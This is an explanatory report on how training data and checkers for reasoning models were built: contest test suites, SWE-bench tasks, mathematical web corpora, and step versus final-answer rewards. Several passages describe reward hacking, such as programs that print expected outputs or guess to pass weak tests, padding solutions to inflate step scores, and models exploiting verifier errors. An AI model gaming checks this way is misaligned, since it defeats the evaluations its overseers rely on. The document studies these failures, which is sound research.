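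To produce more tests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising or lowering integers or swapping characters in strings. They ran 30 correct human programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer. They also dropped problems with fewer than five tests beyond the published examples, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program could pass the latter by always printing the same thing, such as "YES".

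These measures caught most wrong programs but not most slow ones. Changing a few characters in a short input leaves it short, so the new tests rarely exposed slow programs. The 4% figure also covers only the validation problems, which the team used to compare models. These had an average of 190 generated tests each, compared with 79 for the training problems, which the team did not filter in this way. Wrong programs therefore probably passed more often on the training problems.

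The team allowed up to 10 hours of processor time per problem for this work, or at most about 133,000 hours for the whole training set. A laboratory with 2,000 processor cores could do that in about three days. By 2022, a large laboratory could therefore largely fix the shortage of contest tests, at least for catching wrong answers.

Unlike later reasoning models, AlphaCode learned from human attempts at contest problems instead of its own. DeepMind trained its models, the largest of which had 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on human contest submissions. The second stage used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of attempts. For each new problem, the system wrote up to a million programs and discarded the about 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by their behavior and submitted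 at most ten.

With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems held back for testing. In simulations of ten Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 entrants each, it ranked within the top 54.3% on average. Most of that performance came from the very large number of programs it generated for each problem. Only about one program in a hundred passed the example tests, and fewer would have passed the hidden tests, so a single attempt was still very unlikely to succeed. For about 10% of problems, none of its programs passed even the example tests.

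The number of contest problems changed much less than the models did. DeepSeek later trained R1 on about 17,000 contest problems, not many more than CodeContests had in 2022. TACO, a 2023 collection that drew partly on APPS and CodeContests, already had about 25,000 for training. But AlphaCode could write at most 768 tokens per program, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per solution in the last part of its training.

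Scores on APPS rose quickly over these years. The later results in the table come from *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025).

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters (2021) | 3.9% | 0.57% | 0% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters (2022) | 14.4% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-3.5 with CodeChain (2023) | 54.5% | 28.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain (2023) | 71.1% | 55.0% | 23.3% |

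These rows are not strictly comparable. AlphaCode selected its answers from many attempts, and CodeChain has a model revise its own programs. The APPS tests also accept many wrong programs, and the later models may have seen some of the problems in their training text. Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss. By 2023 the best models solved enough contest problems for right-or-wrong marks to be informative.

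### Why weak tests do most harm to weak models

Low success rates and lenient tests make each other worse. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes every test. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

(1 − p)f ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

A test suite that is nearly useless for training one model can be quite adequate for training a better one. If 2% of wrong programs pass the tests and the model writes a correct program 1% of the time, about 66% of the accepted programs are wrong. That share falls to 15% if the model is right 10% of the time, and to 2% if it is right half the time.

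GRPO adds to the problem by rewarding rare successes more strongly. If one program in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87, whether the program is correct or just lucky. A weak model would thus get its strongest reinforcement from lone successes that were quite likely to be false.

A stronger model can instead learn to pass tests without solving the problem. If each answer is either "YES" or "NO", a program that guesses at random passes two single-question tests a quarter of the time. Other programs handle only short inputs or only the cases in the tests. If the model can see the expected outputs, it can write a program that just prints them. When these programs pass, they earn the same reward as a real solution.

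A shortcut that works on many problems, like the word "python" in the experiment with the faulty arithmetic checker, earns a reward every time, so a model can learn to rely on it. Contest organizers have the same problem with human contestants. Wasik and colleagues cite a study of ICPC and Olympiad problems on which generally incorrect algorithms could still score very well. To find such faults, Codeforces lets contestants read a rival's program during a contest and earn points by proposing an input that breaks it.

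### How DeepSeek rebuilt the tests

DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The original tests were not publicly available, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, so DeepSeek made new ones in three stages.

1. DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier model from the company, wrote short programs that generate test inputs for each problem.
2. DeepSeek ran correct human submissions on these inputs and used the results to remove invalid tests.
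3. It ran incorrect submissions on the remaining tests and selected sets of tests that exposed their faults.

The first stage addressed the weakness that CodeContests had left. In its prompt, DeepSeek asked for varied and adversarial inputs, large enough to make inefficient programs exceed the time limit. The prompt included an example problem about strings, with several generators to imitate. One generator made ten random strings of 10,000 letters, and another made a single string of at least 90,000. Others repeated one letter throughout or alternated between two, because such regular patterns can be the worst case for an algorithm that is fast on random text.

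The second stage is needed because a generated input may break the rules of the problem. If the input contains a number outside the permitted range, for instance, even a correct program can give a meaningless result. The third stage uses rejected submissions from the contest archives. CodeContests has about 360 rejected C++ submissions for each training problem, and every one contains a mistake that a real person made. A test that catches none of them adds little. Because this method selects tests that catch contestants' mistakes, the tests may miss a wrong approach that a model finds in training but no contestant tried.

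This approach depended on better models. DeepMind had also trained a model to write test inputs in 2022, but its inputs were not guaranteed to be valid, and the team used them only to group similar programs. By 2024 a general-purpose model could read a problem statement and write a program that generated suitable inputs. Better models therefore made contest problems more useful, both by solving more of them and by helping to replace the missing tests.

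DeepSeek describes this procedure as part of preparing the worked examples that R1 imitated, not the reward data. It doesn't report how many wrong programs still passed, so its tests can't be compared directly with those of CodeContests. For the contest problems it used for rewards, it says only that the hidden tests were comprehensive and covered both correctness and speed.

Code data remained harder to assemble than math data after R1 appeared. Zhang and colleagues list eight other collections of worked reasoning that research groups built. All include math, but only four include code.

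### From contests to GitHub issues

Contest problems are self-contained, and a solution usually fits in one file. Most programming work consists of changing large existing projects, and the public record of this work is far bigger than any contest archive. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, counts 28 million public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers merge some 500 million proposed changes there each year. The essay attributes language models' success at coding to this abundance of data. Contest archives only partly support the argument, since tens of thousands of checkable problems were available for years before models could use them. But AlphaCode and its successors learned to write code largely from public repositories.

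GitHub also provides checkable problems. Users describe a project's faults in written reports called issues, and a developer who fixes one often adds tests to show that the fix works. To make a task, researchers take the project as it was before the fix, give the model the issue and run the tests on the model's version. Some tests fail before the model's change and should pass after it. Others already pass and should keep passing, which shows that the change has not broken something else. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model was trained on about 8,000 of these tasks, each with an issue, faulty code and tests that fail at least in part.

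SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, made this format popular. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of its tasks, which human reviewers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The research organization Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Auditors also found many flawed tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

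OpenAI's audit found the opposite error from the one in the contest sets, with tests that reject correct solutions. A contest author writes a full specification first and then tests that any correct program should pass. A developer who fixes an issue writes tests for one particular fix, and these may require a function name or an error message that the issue never mentions, so a model can solve the reported problem and still fail. In training, this wastes good attempts and favors those that happen to match the original developer's choices.

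The tests for a fix can also be too lenient, because the developer may have checked only the case in the bug report. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes one remedy, which is to run the project's original tests and have a model write more for the issue, since writing a test is usually easier than writing the fix. Contest archives offer hundreds of accepted and rejected programs for checking such tests, but a GitHub issue typically comes with a single accepted fix.

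## What did training on mathematical text from the web and arXiv contribute?

Training on mathematical web pages raised the share of MATH problems that models could solve from a few percent to a quarter or a third, high enough for right-or-wrong marks to be informative. Experiments from 2025 suggest that the choice of text also affects how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Research papers from arXiv, a free online archive, made up much of the early collections, but DeepSeek found no benefit when it tested them separately.

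### How web pages lost their formulas

Much of the text used to train base models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 200 billion web pages. An extraction program strips out each page's code and keeps the readable text, and many formulas disappear with the code. Mathematicians usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which x² is "x^2". Some sites show the formula as a picture and keep the LaTeX in the picture's web address, while others store it in a hidden tag. Many put it between dollar signs or other markers, and a script called MathJax draws the formula when the page loads. Standard extraction tools don't handle all these cases, so a worked solution can lose its equations.

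Google researchers avoided most of this loss for Minerva, a family of models they built by training the company's general PaLM models further on technical text. They searched for web pages whose code contained either of two strings typical of mathematical notation, then copied the LaTeX out of the tags that held it (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). This worked for about 80% of the pages. They discarded the formulas in the rest, most of which used another format.

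Google did not release its collection. *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) aimed to build a public equivalent from Common Crawl, but Google's method extracted very few formulas there. The team suspects that Google's copies of the pages were different. Common Crawl saves a page before MathJax has run, so the tags that Google relied on are mostly missing. The team had to detect whether a page used MathJax, identify the markers its author had chosen and extract the text between them. They also wrote rules for six other ways of encoding formulas.

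### Four collections

Minerva's collection of mathematical text had 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from 1.2 million arXiv papers. Lewkowycz and colleagues dropped papers that were extremely long or had no section headings. Web pages and papers each made up 47.5% of the training mix, and general text made up the remaining 5%.

OpenWebMath has 14.7 billion tokens, all from the web. After extracting the formulas, Paster and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify mathematical pages by predicting, from the surrounding words alone, whether a page had originally contained LaTeX. The score needed to keep a page was low if it had formulas and high if it didn't. They also removed near-duplicates and pages that a language model trained on mathematics rated as poor text, and they inspected the most common websites by hand. Forum pages are the largest group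 in the dataset. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 18% of the documents.

In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) combined OpenWebMath with 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers and 11 billion tokens of mathematical code to make the 55-billion-token Proof-Pile-2. They created Llemma by continuing to train Code Llama, an open model specialized in programming, on this dataset. Based on short trial runs, they drew twice as much text from the web as from arXiv, although the arXiv part of the dataset was larger. Training the smaller Llemma model took about 23,000 A100 chip-hours, or roughly four days on 256 chips.

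DeepSeek used OpenWebMath as a starting point for finding more pages like it. Shao and colleagues describe a procedure that they repeated four times.

1. They trained a classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath as positive examples and 500,000 other web pages as negative ones.
2. The classifier scored the pages in Common Crawl, and the team kept the highest-ranking ones, 40 billion tokens in the first round.
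3. The team looked for websites from which the classifier had already selected more than 10% of the pages, and people marked the sections of those sites that contained mathematics.
4. Pages from these sections that the classifier had missed became new positive examples, and training started again.

The first classifier had missed many pages because its examples were too similar to one another. By the fourth round, nearly 98% of the selected text had already appeared in the third, so the team stopped. It had collected 35.5 million pages, mostly in English and Chinese, containing 120 billion tokens. DeepSeek also removed any passage that shared ten consecutive words with a test such as GSM8K or MATH.

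### How much the models gained

The table compares each model with the model its developers started from. All scores come from prompts with a few worked examples.

| Model | Starting model | Parameters | GSM8K, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | PaLM | 8 billion | 4.1% → 16.2% | 1.5% → 14.1% |
| Minerva | PaLM | 62 billion | 33.0% → 52.4% | 4.4% → 27.6% |
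| Minerva | PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5% → 58.8% | 8.8% → 33.6% |
| Llemma | Code Llama | 7 billion | 10.5% → 36.4% | 4.5% → 18.0% |
| Llemma | Code Llama | 34 billion | 29.6% → 51.5% | 12.2% → 25.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base | DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | 29.0% → 64.2% | 12.5% → 36.2% |

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a Minerva model 77 times its size. The web collection made up only 56% of the 500 billion tokens in this training stage, so the gain doesn't come from that collection alone. The rest was mostly code, with some papers and general text. The largest Minerva model gained very little on GSM8K, perhaps because PaLM already handled such simple problems fairly well. That Minerva model also trained on just 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through its own collection.

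Broad mathematical text helped much more than a small set of worked solutions. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest PaLM model on the MATH training problems and their solutions, its score rose from 1.5% to at most 5.6%. The smallest Minerva model scored 14.1%, and the same fine-tuning did not improve it.

Shao and colleagues also compared the collections directly by training a separate copy of one general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each collection for 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller collections as needed. MathPile, another open collection, consists mostly of arXiv papers.

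| Collection | Tokens | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH (in Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The token counts differ slightly from the published ones because DeepSeek used its own tokenizer. Size explains part of DeepSeek's lead, since the copies of the model trained on smaller collections soon stopped improving. But the copy trained on DeepSeek's collection was already ahead of the one trained on Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, before either had seen any text twice, so DeepSeek's pages were probably better on average too.

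MathPile's result suggested that research papers were of little use for these tests, and a second experiment supported this. When DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter code model on 28 billion tokens of arXiv papers alone, the model's MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.1%. This may be because papers typically assume the reader can do routine calculations, while forum answers often show every step. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help larger models or work better when mixed with other text, and DeepSeek kept 10% arXiv text in its training mix.

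### Problems with answers in the collections

Some of the web pages contained the kind of material that developers later used for rewards. The sites that supplied the most pages to OpenWebMath include Socratic, a homework-help site, and GMAT Club, a forum for discussing business-school admission test questions. When Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web pages in Minerva's training data for text resembling MATH problems the model had solved, many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites with questions and solutions, although none was the same problem.

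Azerbayev and colleagues searched OpenWebMath for runs of 30 words shared with MATH test problems and found matches for 348 problems, about 7% of the test. Of 100 matching pages they read, 50 gave a solution with the correct answer, though only one of those solutions was the same as the official one. Another 41 had no solution, and the remaining nine had a wrong or missing answer. Only two GSM8K test problems matched, as one would expect of a set written from scratch.

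Models therefore also saw checkable problems as ordinary training text, with no checker involved, but they do not seem to have memorized many answers. The larger Llemma model solved 6.08% of the hardest MATH problems that had a match in its training data and 6.39% of those that did not. It was not consistently better on matched problems at the easier levels either. The search for matches would have missed reworded copies, so the model may still have benefited from having seen some problems before.

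### What the text did for reward training

Models could now solve many contest problems at least occasionally, which was the important change for reinforcement learning. Lewkowycz and colleagues had the 62-billion-parameter Minerva try each MATH problem 256 times, and it reached the correct answer at least once on 84.5% of them. After correcting for answers reached through faulty reasoning, they estimated that the true figure was above 68%. In a separate check of single attempts, about 8% of the solutions with a correct answer had flawed reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems.

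Google therefore had a model that could learn from rewards on contest problems by June 2022, more than two years before o1. The Minerva paper reports results from fine-tuning and majority voting but not from training with rewards, and its solutions were limited to 512 tokens, too few for long chains of thought. Researchers without access to Google's models had to wait longer for comparable base models. The OpenWebMath dataset and the Llemma models appeared in October 2023, and DeepSeekMath followed four months later.

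*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later tested the effect of the text more directly. It used GRPO to train two open base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on the same MATH problems, with 16 solutions per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per solution. Qwen improved considerably on every test, while Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. Llama had started putting an answer box at the beginning of its output and then repeating itself until it reached the token limit. A model that answers before it reasons can't learn to reason better from rewards on its answers, because the reasoning doesn't affect them.

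Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on more text before reinforcement learning, a stage known as mid-training. They trained separate copies on 20 billion tokens from different mathematical web collections, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The collections were the open sets FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, and a larger set the team built in the style of MegaMath-Web-Pro. Before reinforcement learning, the FineMath-4plus copy scored only slightly worse than the other two copies. Afterwards it was well behind, having gained little and developed the same habit of boxing an answer first and repeating itself.

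The usual tests of a base model therefore missed much of what the text had contributed. As the team increased the training text to as much as 100 billion tokens, results after reinforcement learning kept improving, often without any visible gain in the tests beforehand. The Llama models trained on an extra 220 billion tokens matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning.

Part of the gain may come from habits of presentation rather than mathematical knowledge. Llama's main fault was the order in which it wrote things, and mathematical pages contain many examples of working that leads to an answer. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and short worked answers, which did not help until they also added about 1% general conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. Long chains of thought helped without the conversations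 but made later training unstable, with sudden drops in performance.

The quality of the text also depended on better models. *MegaMath* (2025), the source of MegaMath-Web-Pro, reused DeepSeek's method of training a classifier on OpenWebMath pages. To build their larger set, Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade millions of pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in studying mathematics, then trained a classifier on the grades. The same Llama model cleaned up the selected pages, many of which were badly structured. Nobody could have prepared text this way with the open models of 2022. The experiment doesn't show whether the selection or the cleaning mattered more.

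Qwen's advantage is harder to explain because Alibaba has not published its training text. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math, a specialized sister model, describes up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of it synthetic. That would be more than eight times the size of DeepSeek's collection, but the general Qwen2.5 models may not have been trained on the same data.

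Companies keep most of their training text secret, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a setting in which they controlled what a model saw at every stage of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard tasks unlike the training problems, with the same computing budget. The model also needed a little early exposure to rare types of context before it could reason in them. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) mentions a related study in which researchers added artificial examples of useful reasoning habits during mid-training and got better results after reinforcement learning, though only with small data sets and narrow tasks.

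These results all agree, but the controlled ones come from small models or artificial tasks, and a much larger base model may already have the habits that Llama lacked. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that earlier training may set a basic limit on what RLVR can achieve, and proposes moving some of the reinforcement learning into mid-training, where the model would practise reasoning on ordinary text. If this is right, a developer whose model has stopped improving may gain more from better training text than from more checkable problems.

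## Why did human labels on each reasoning step give way to final-answer checks?

Step labels cost far more than answer keys, and people could not have marked the millions of solutions a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore had to train a verifier to stand in for the labellers, but a model that trains against such a verifier for long enough can learn to exploit its mistakes. Step labels had still looked like the better method in 2023, and they catch a kind of error that answer keys can't.

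### Right answers from wrong steps

That error is a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from one of its models. If Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, how many masks does he use every two days? The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. An answer matcher would mark this solution correct.

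The DeepMind team compared outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer) with process supervision (feedback on the steps) on GSM8K, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they followed STaR, prompting the model with five worked examples and repeatedly training it on solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate GSM8K's written solutions.

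They also trained two verifiers to choose among finished solutions. One learned from final-answer marks, as in OpenAI's GSM8K experiment. The other was a process reward model, which scores each step and needed human labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. After cleaning, the team had 1,560 labelled solutions. The final-answer verifier could learn from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 680,000 in all, because a program marked its solutions.

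For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a verifier picked one. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each method for faulty steps.

| Training | Method of picking | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
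| Answer key | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on the answer key alone gave nearly as many correct answers as imitation, but more of them contained faulty steps. The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution and 31.7% if one was enough. The differences among the last four rows are smaller than that gap.

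The human step labels added little to what the outcome verifier had already learned. Its scores matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer marks it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer.

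The experiment also shows how much STaR depended on its base model. GPT-J reached 10.7% on GSM8K with this method, while DeepMind's model rose from 45.7% before training to 63.6% with a single answer per problem. By November 2022, an answer key and a good base model were enough for a large gain on easy problems.

### PRM800K

OpenAI made the same comparison on MATH, with far more step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions written by GPT-4. Labellers marked steps as good, neutral or bad, and the labels stop at the first bad step. A person without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong, so labelling the steps takes little extra work.

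Because human labels were expensive, the team used active learning to select the most instructive solutions for labelling. A preliminary verifier helped choose them, and the selection favoured solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment with this approach, 80% of the chosen solutions were of that kind, and each label was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Even this method relied on an answer key to identify the wrong answers.

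For each problem in MATH-500, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions and each verifier chose one. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these estimates to score the whole solution. Its choices were right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. The model also beat the outcome verifier, 72.9% to 63.8%, on 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests that the models could not have seen.

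Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels work better because they show where a solution goes wrong. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a verifier learns little from a label that only marks the whole solution wrong. The comparison was not entirely clean, because the outcome verifier had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so they repeated it with smaller verifiers that all trained on the same solutions. This time they used the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels again worked better. They think DeepMind found no such advantage because its set of step labels was so small.

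OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added a safety argument. Training on step labels rewards reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding only the outcome may reinforce reasoning that nobody would approve. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but OpenAI described the tax for process supervision as negative, meaning that it improved performance, at least in mathematics.

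These results come from choosing among finished solutions. The generator did not learn from the scores, so the results don't show what happens when a model trains against a process reward model and its solutions change to suit the scores.

### Step labels from an answer key

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the human labellers and did train a model on the scores. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer, and they estimated this by trial:

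1. Two models each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH.
2. From each step of each solution, another model wrote eight different completions.
3. A program compared the final answers with the key and labelled the step good if at least one was correct.

Labelling a ten-step solution takes about 80 completions, and the team labelled some 440,000 solutions. This took a lot of computing, though the team says it was much cheaper than paying people. On 160 steps that the team had marked by hand, the automatic labels were up to 86% accurate. Accuracy peaked at four completions per step and then fell, because a bad step is more likely to reach the right answer by luck when there are more attempts. If a faulty step leads to the right answer 5% of the time, four completions will label it good in 19% of cases and eight in 34%.

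The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with a reward after every step. Its GSM8K score rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, and its MATH score rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. When an outcome verifier gave one reward at the end instead, the scores reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards added about two percentage points on each benchmark. Both runs used trained verifiers, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with simply matching the final answer to the correct one.

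*Math-Shepherd* also reported early problems with both human step labels and trained verifiers. On MATH, a verifier trained on the automatic labels outperformed one trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this partly to their dataset being four times larger, and partly to PRM800K's labels being for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test. Human step labels, unlike an answer key, therefore become less useful when the model changes. After the verifier was used to train a model with reinforcement learning, a majority vote among 256 of the model's solutions scored 42.3% on MATH-500, while using the verifier to choose a solution scored only 41.1%. The researchers concluded that the original verifier was too weak to supervise the improved model.

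### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

Several of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked at DeepSeek, which tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. DeepSeek wrote that scoring steps with a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the trained model finds ways to score highly without reasoning better. The verifier would also need repeated retraining. DeepSeek gave these reasons without measurements, so outsiders can't tell how far the attempts fell short.

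The scale of training was reason enough not to rely on human labels. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions, so even one human label per solution would have required more than six times as many labels as PRM800K contains. Only a trained verifier could have scored that many steps, and it would have added a large model to the training run just after GRPO had removed one.

Steps become harder to define as chains of thought grow longer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step and proposes one, under which a single incorrect step always leads to a wrong final answer. A reasoning model can make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right answer, so such solutions don't fit this definition. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model squares an equation twice, breaks off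 with "Wait, wait" and goes back to the original equation. The abandoned algebra isn't necessarily false, and labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it was a good step, a neutral one or a detour to discourage.

A model can hack step-level rewards simply by adding steps. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 9, and padding it with ten trivial but true steps that also score 0.9 raises the total to 18. Averaging the scores removes the bonus for length, but easy steps can still dilute a bad one. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step feedback can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning. DeepSeek took a similar precaution with its model of human preferences, which it needed for ordinary conversation. It used that model's rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement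 learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Long chains of thought also reduced the need for a verifier when a model answers a question. Step scores had given their best results when used to choose among many separate attempts, none of which could build on another. A reasoning model can find and correct an error within one attempt. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain, from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt.

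DeepSeek gave up some control over the reasoning by relying on final-answer checks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. The model that rated helpfulness saw only the final summary, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI had hoped that people would approve each step, but DeepSeek's design did not include this. Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to match, so a grader must still judge their reasoning.

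Checking final answers avoided a shortage of human labels that might have delayed reasoning models. If progress had required expert labels on every step, developers would have had to buy many millions of them for each new model, whereas answer keys already existed in large numbers.

### Step scores after R1

Researchers kept working on step scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models, which give these scores, typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. *R-PRM* (2025) had an open Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write eight solutions per problem and tested different ways of choosing one. The table gives average scores over six sets of problems.

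| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with no choice | 41.0% |
| *Math-Shepherd* verifier | 42.3% |
| Llemma verifier trained on PRM800K | 43.9% |
| Majority vote | 48.0% |
| The paper's own process reward model | 49.6% |
| At least one of the eight correct | 61.4% |

Most of the step verifiers did worse than counting votes, which needs no extra model. The paper's own process reward model beat voting by only 1.6 points.

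Newer methods learn step scores from final answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained a verifier on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, marked only right or wrong. The score for a step comes from comparing two language models:

r = β × log(p_verifier ÷ p_reference)

Here p_verifier is the probability the verifier assigns to the step, p_reference is the probability a reference model assigns to it, and β is a constant. Training adjusts the verifier so that the step scores of a correct solution add up to more than those of a wrong one, and each step's share of the total becomes its reward. Adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement, which was a stronger version of a result DeepMind had found in 2022.

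PRIME, a training method from 2025, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, PRIME derives the step rewards during training and combines them with the outcome reward. Its verifier keeps learning from new solutions, so it need not fall behind the model as *Math-Shepherd*'s did. PURE, another method in the survey, discourages models from padding solutions with extra steps. It gives every step up to and including the worst one the lowest step score in the solution, and gives later steps zero.

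Small models generally do better with such additions. *AIRL-S* (2025) reports higher accuracy than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. Its model averaged 55.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 50.2% for PRIME from the same starting model. *rePIRL* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, without an outcome reward, and still improved its MATH-500 result by 13.6%. So reward hacking is not inevitable, although small experiments put much less pressure on a verifier than R1's training did. *VeriGate* (2026) still considers process reward models unsafe as the main source of reward, because the model being trained can exploit their systematic errors.

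None of this establishes that step rewards beat outcome rewards when both use the same amount of computing. The comparisons use the same base model and problems, but the step verifier is a second model that takes extra computing to train and run. A fair comparison would let the run with a plain checker use that extra computing for more attempts per problem or longer training. The gains so far also come mostly from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether they would hold in a training run as long as R1-Zero's.

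## What problems were the first reasoning models trained on?

DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 80,000 checkable problems in math, programming, science and logic. OpenAI has published no comparable account for o1. Researchers who wanted to reproduce R1 built their own collections in 2025, and most of them drew on the same few public sources.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought, and that the process was highly data-efficient. The model's system card, which is mainly about safety, lists public data, data from partnerships and data sets made in-house. Neither document gives the number of training problems, their sources or how OpenAI graded the answers. OpenAI may have used the same kinds of problems as DeepSeek, but these documents don't show whether it did.

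DeepSeek did not release R1's training problems either, but *DeepSeek-R1* has a table of them.

| Type | Problems | Contents | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | Exam and contest questions, from regional contests to international olympiads | Answer matcher |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contest problems and faults in GitHub projects | Test suite |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions with four to eight options | Comparison with the correct option |
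| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers, classic puzzles and program-generated puzzles | Comparison with the correct option or number |

The number of code problems is unclear. The table gives 17,000 for contest problems and bug fixing together, but the text lists 17,000 contest problems "along with" 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, so the overall total is either 80,000 or 88,000.

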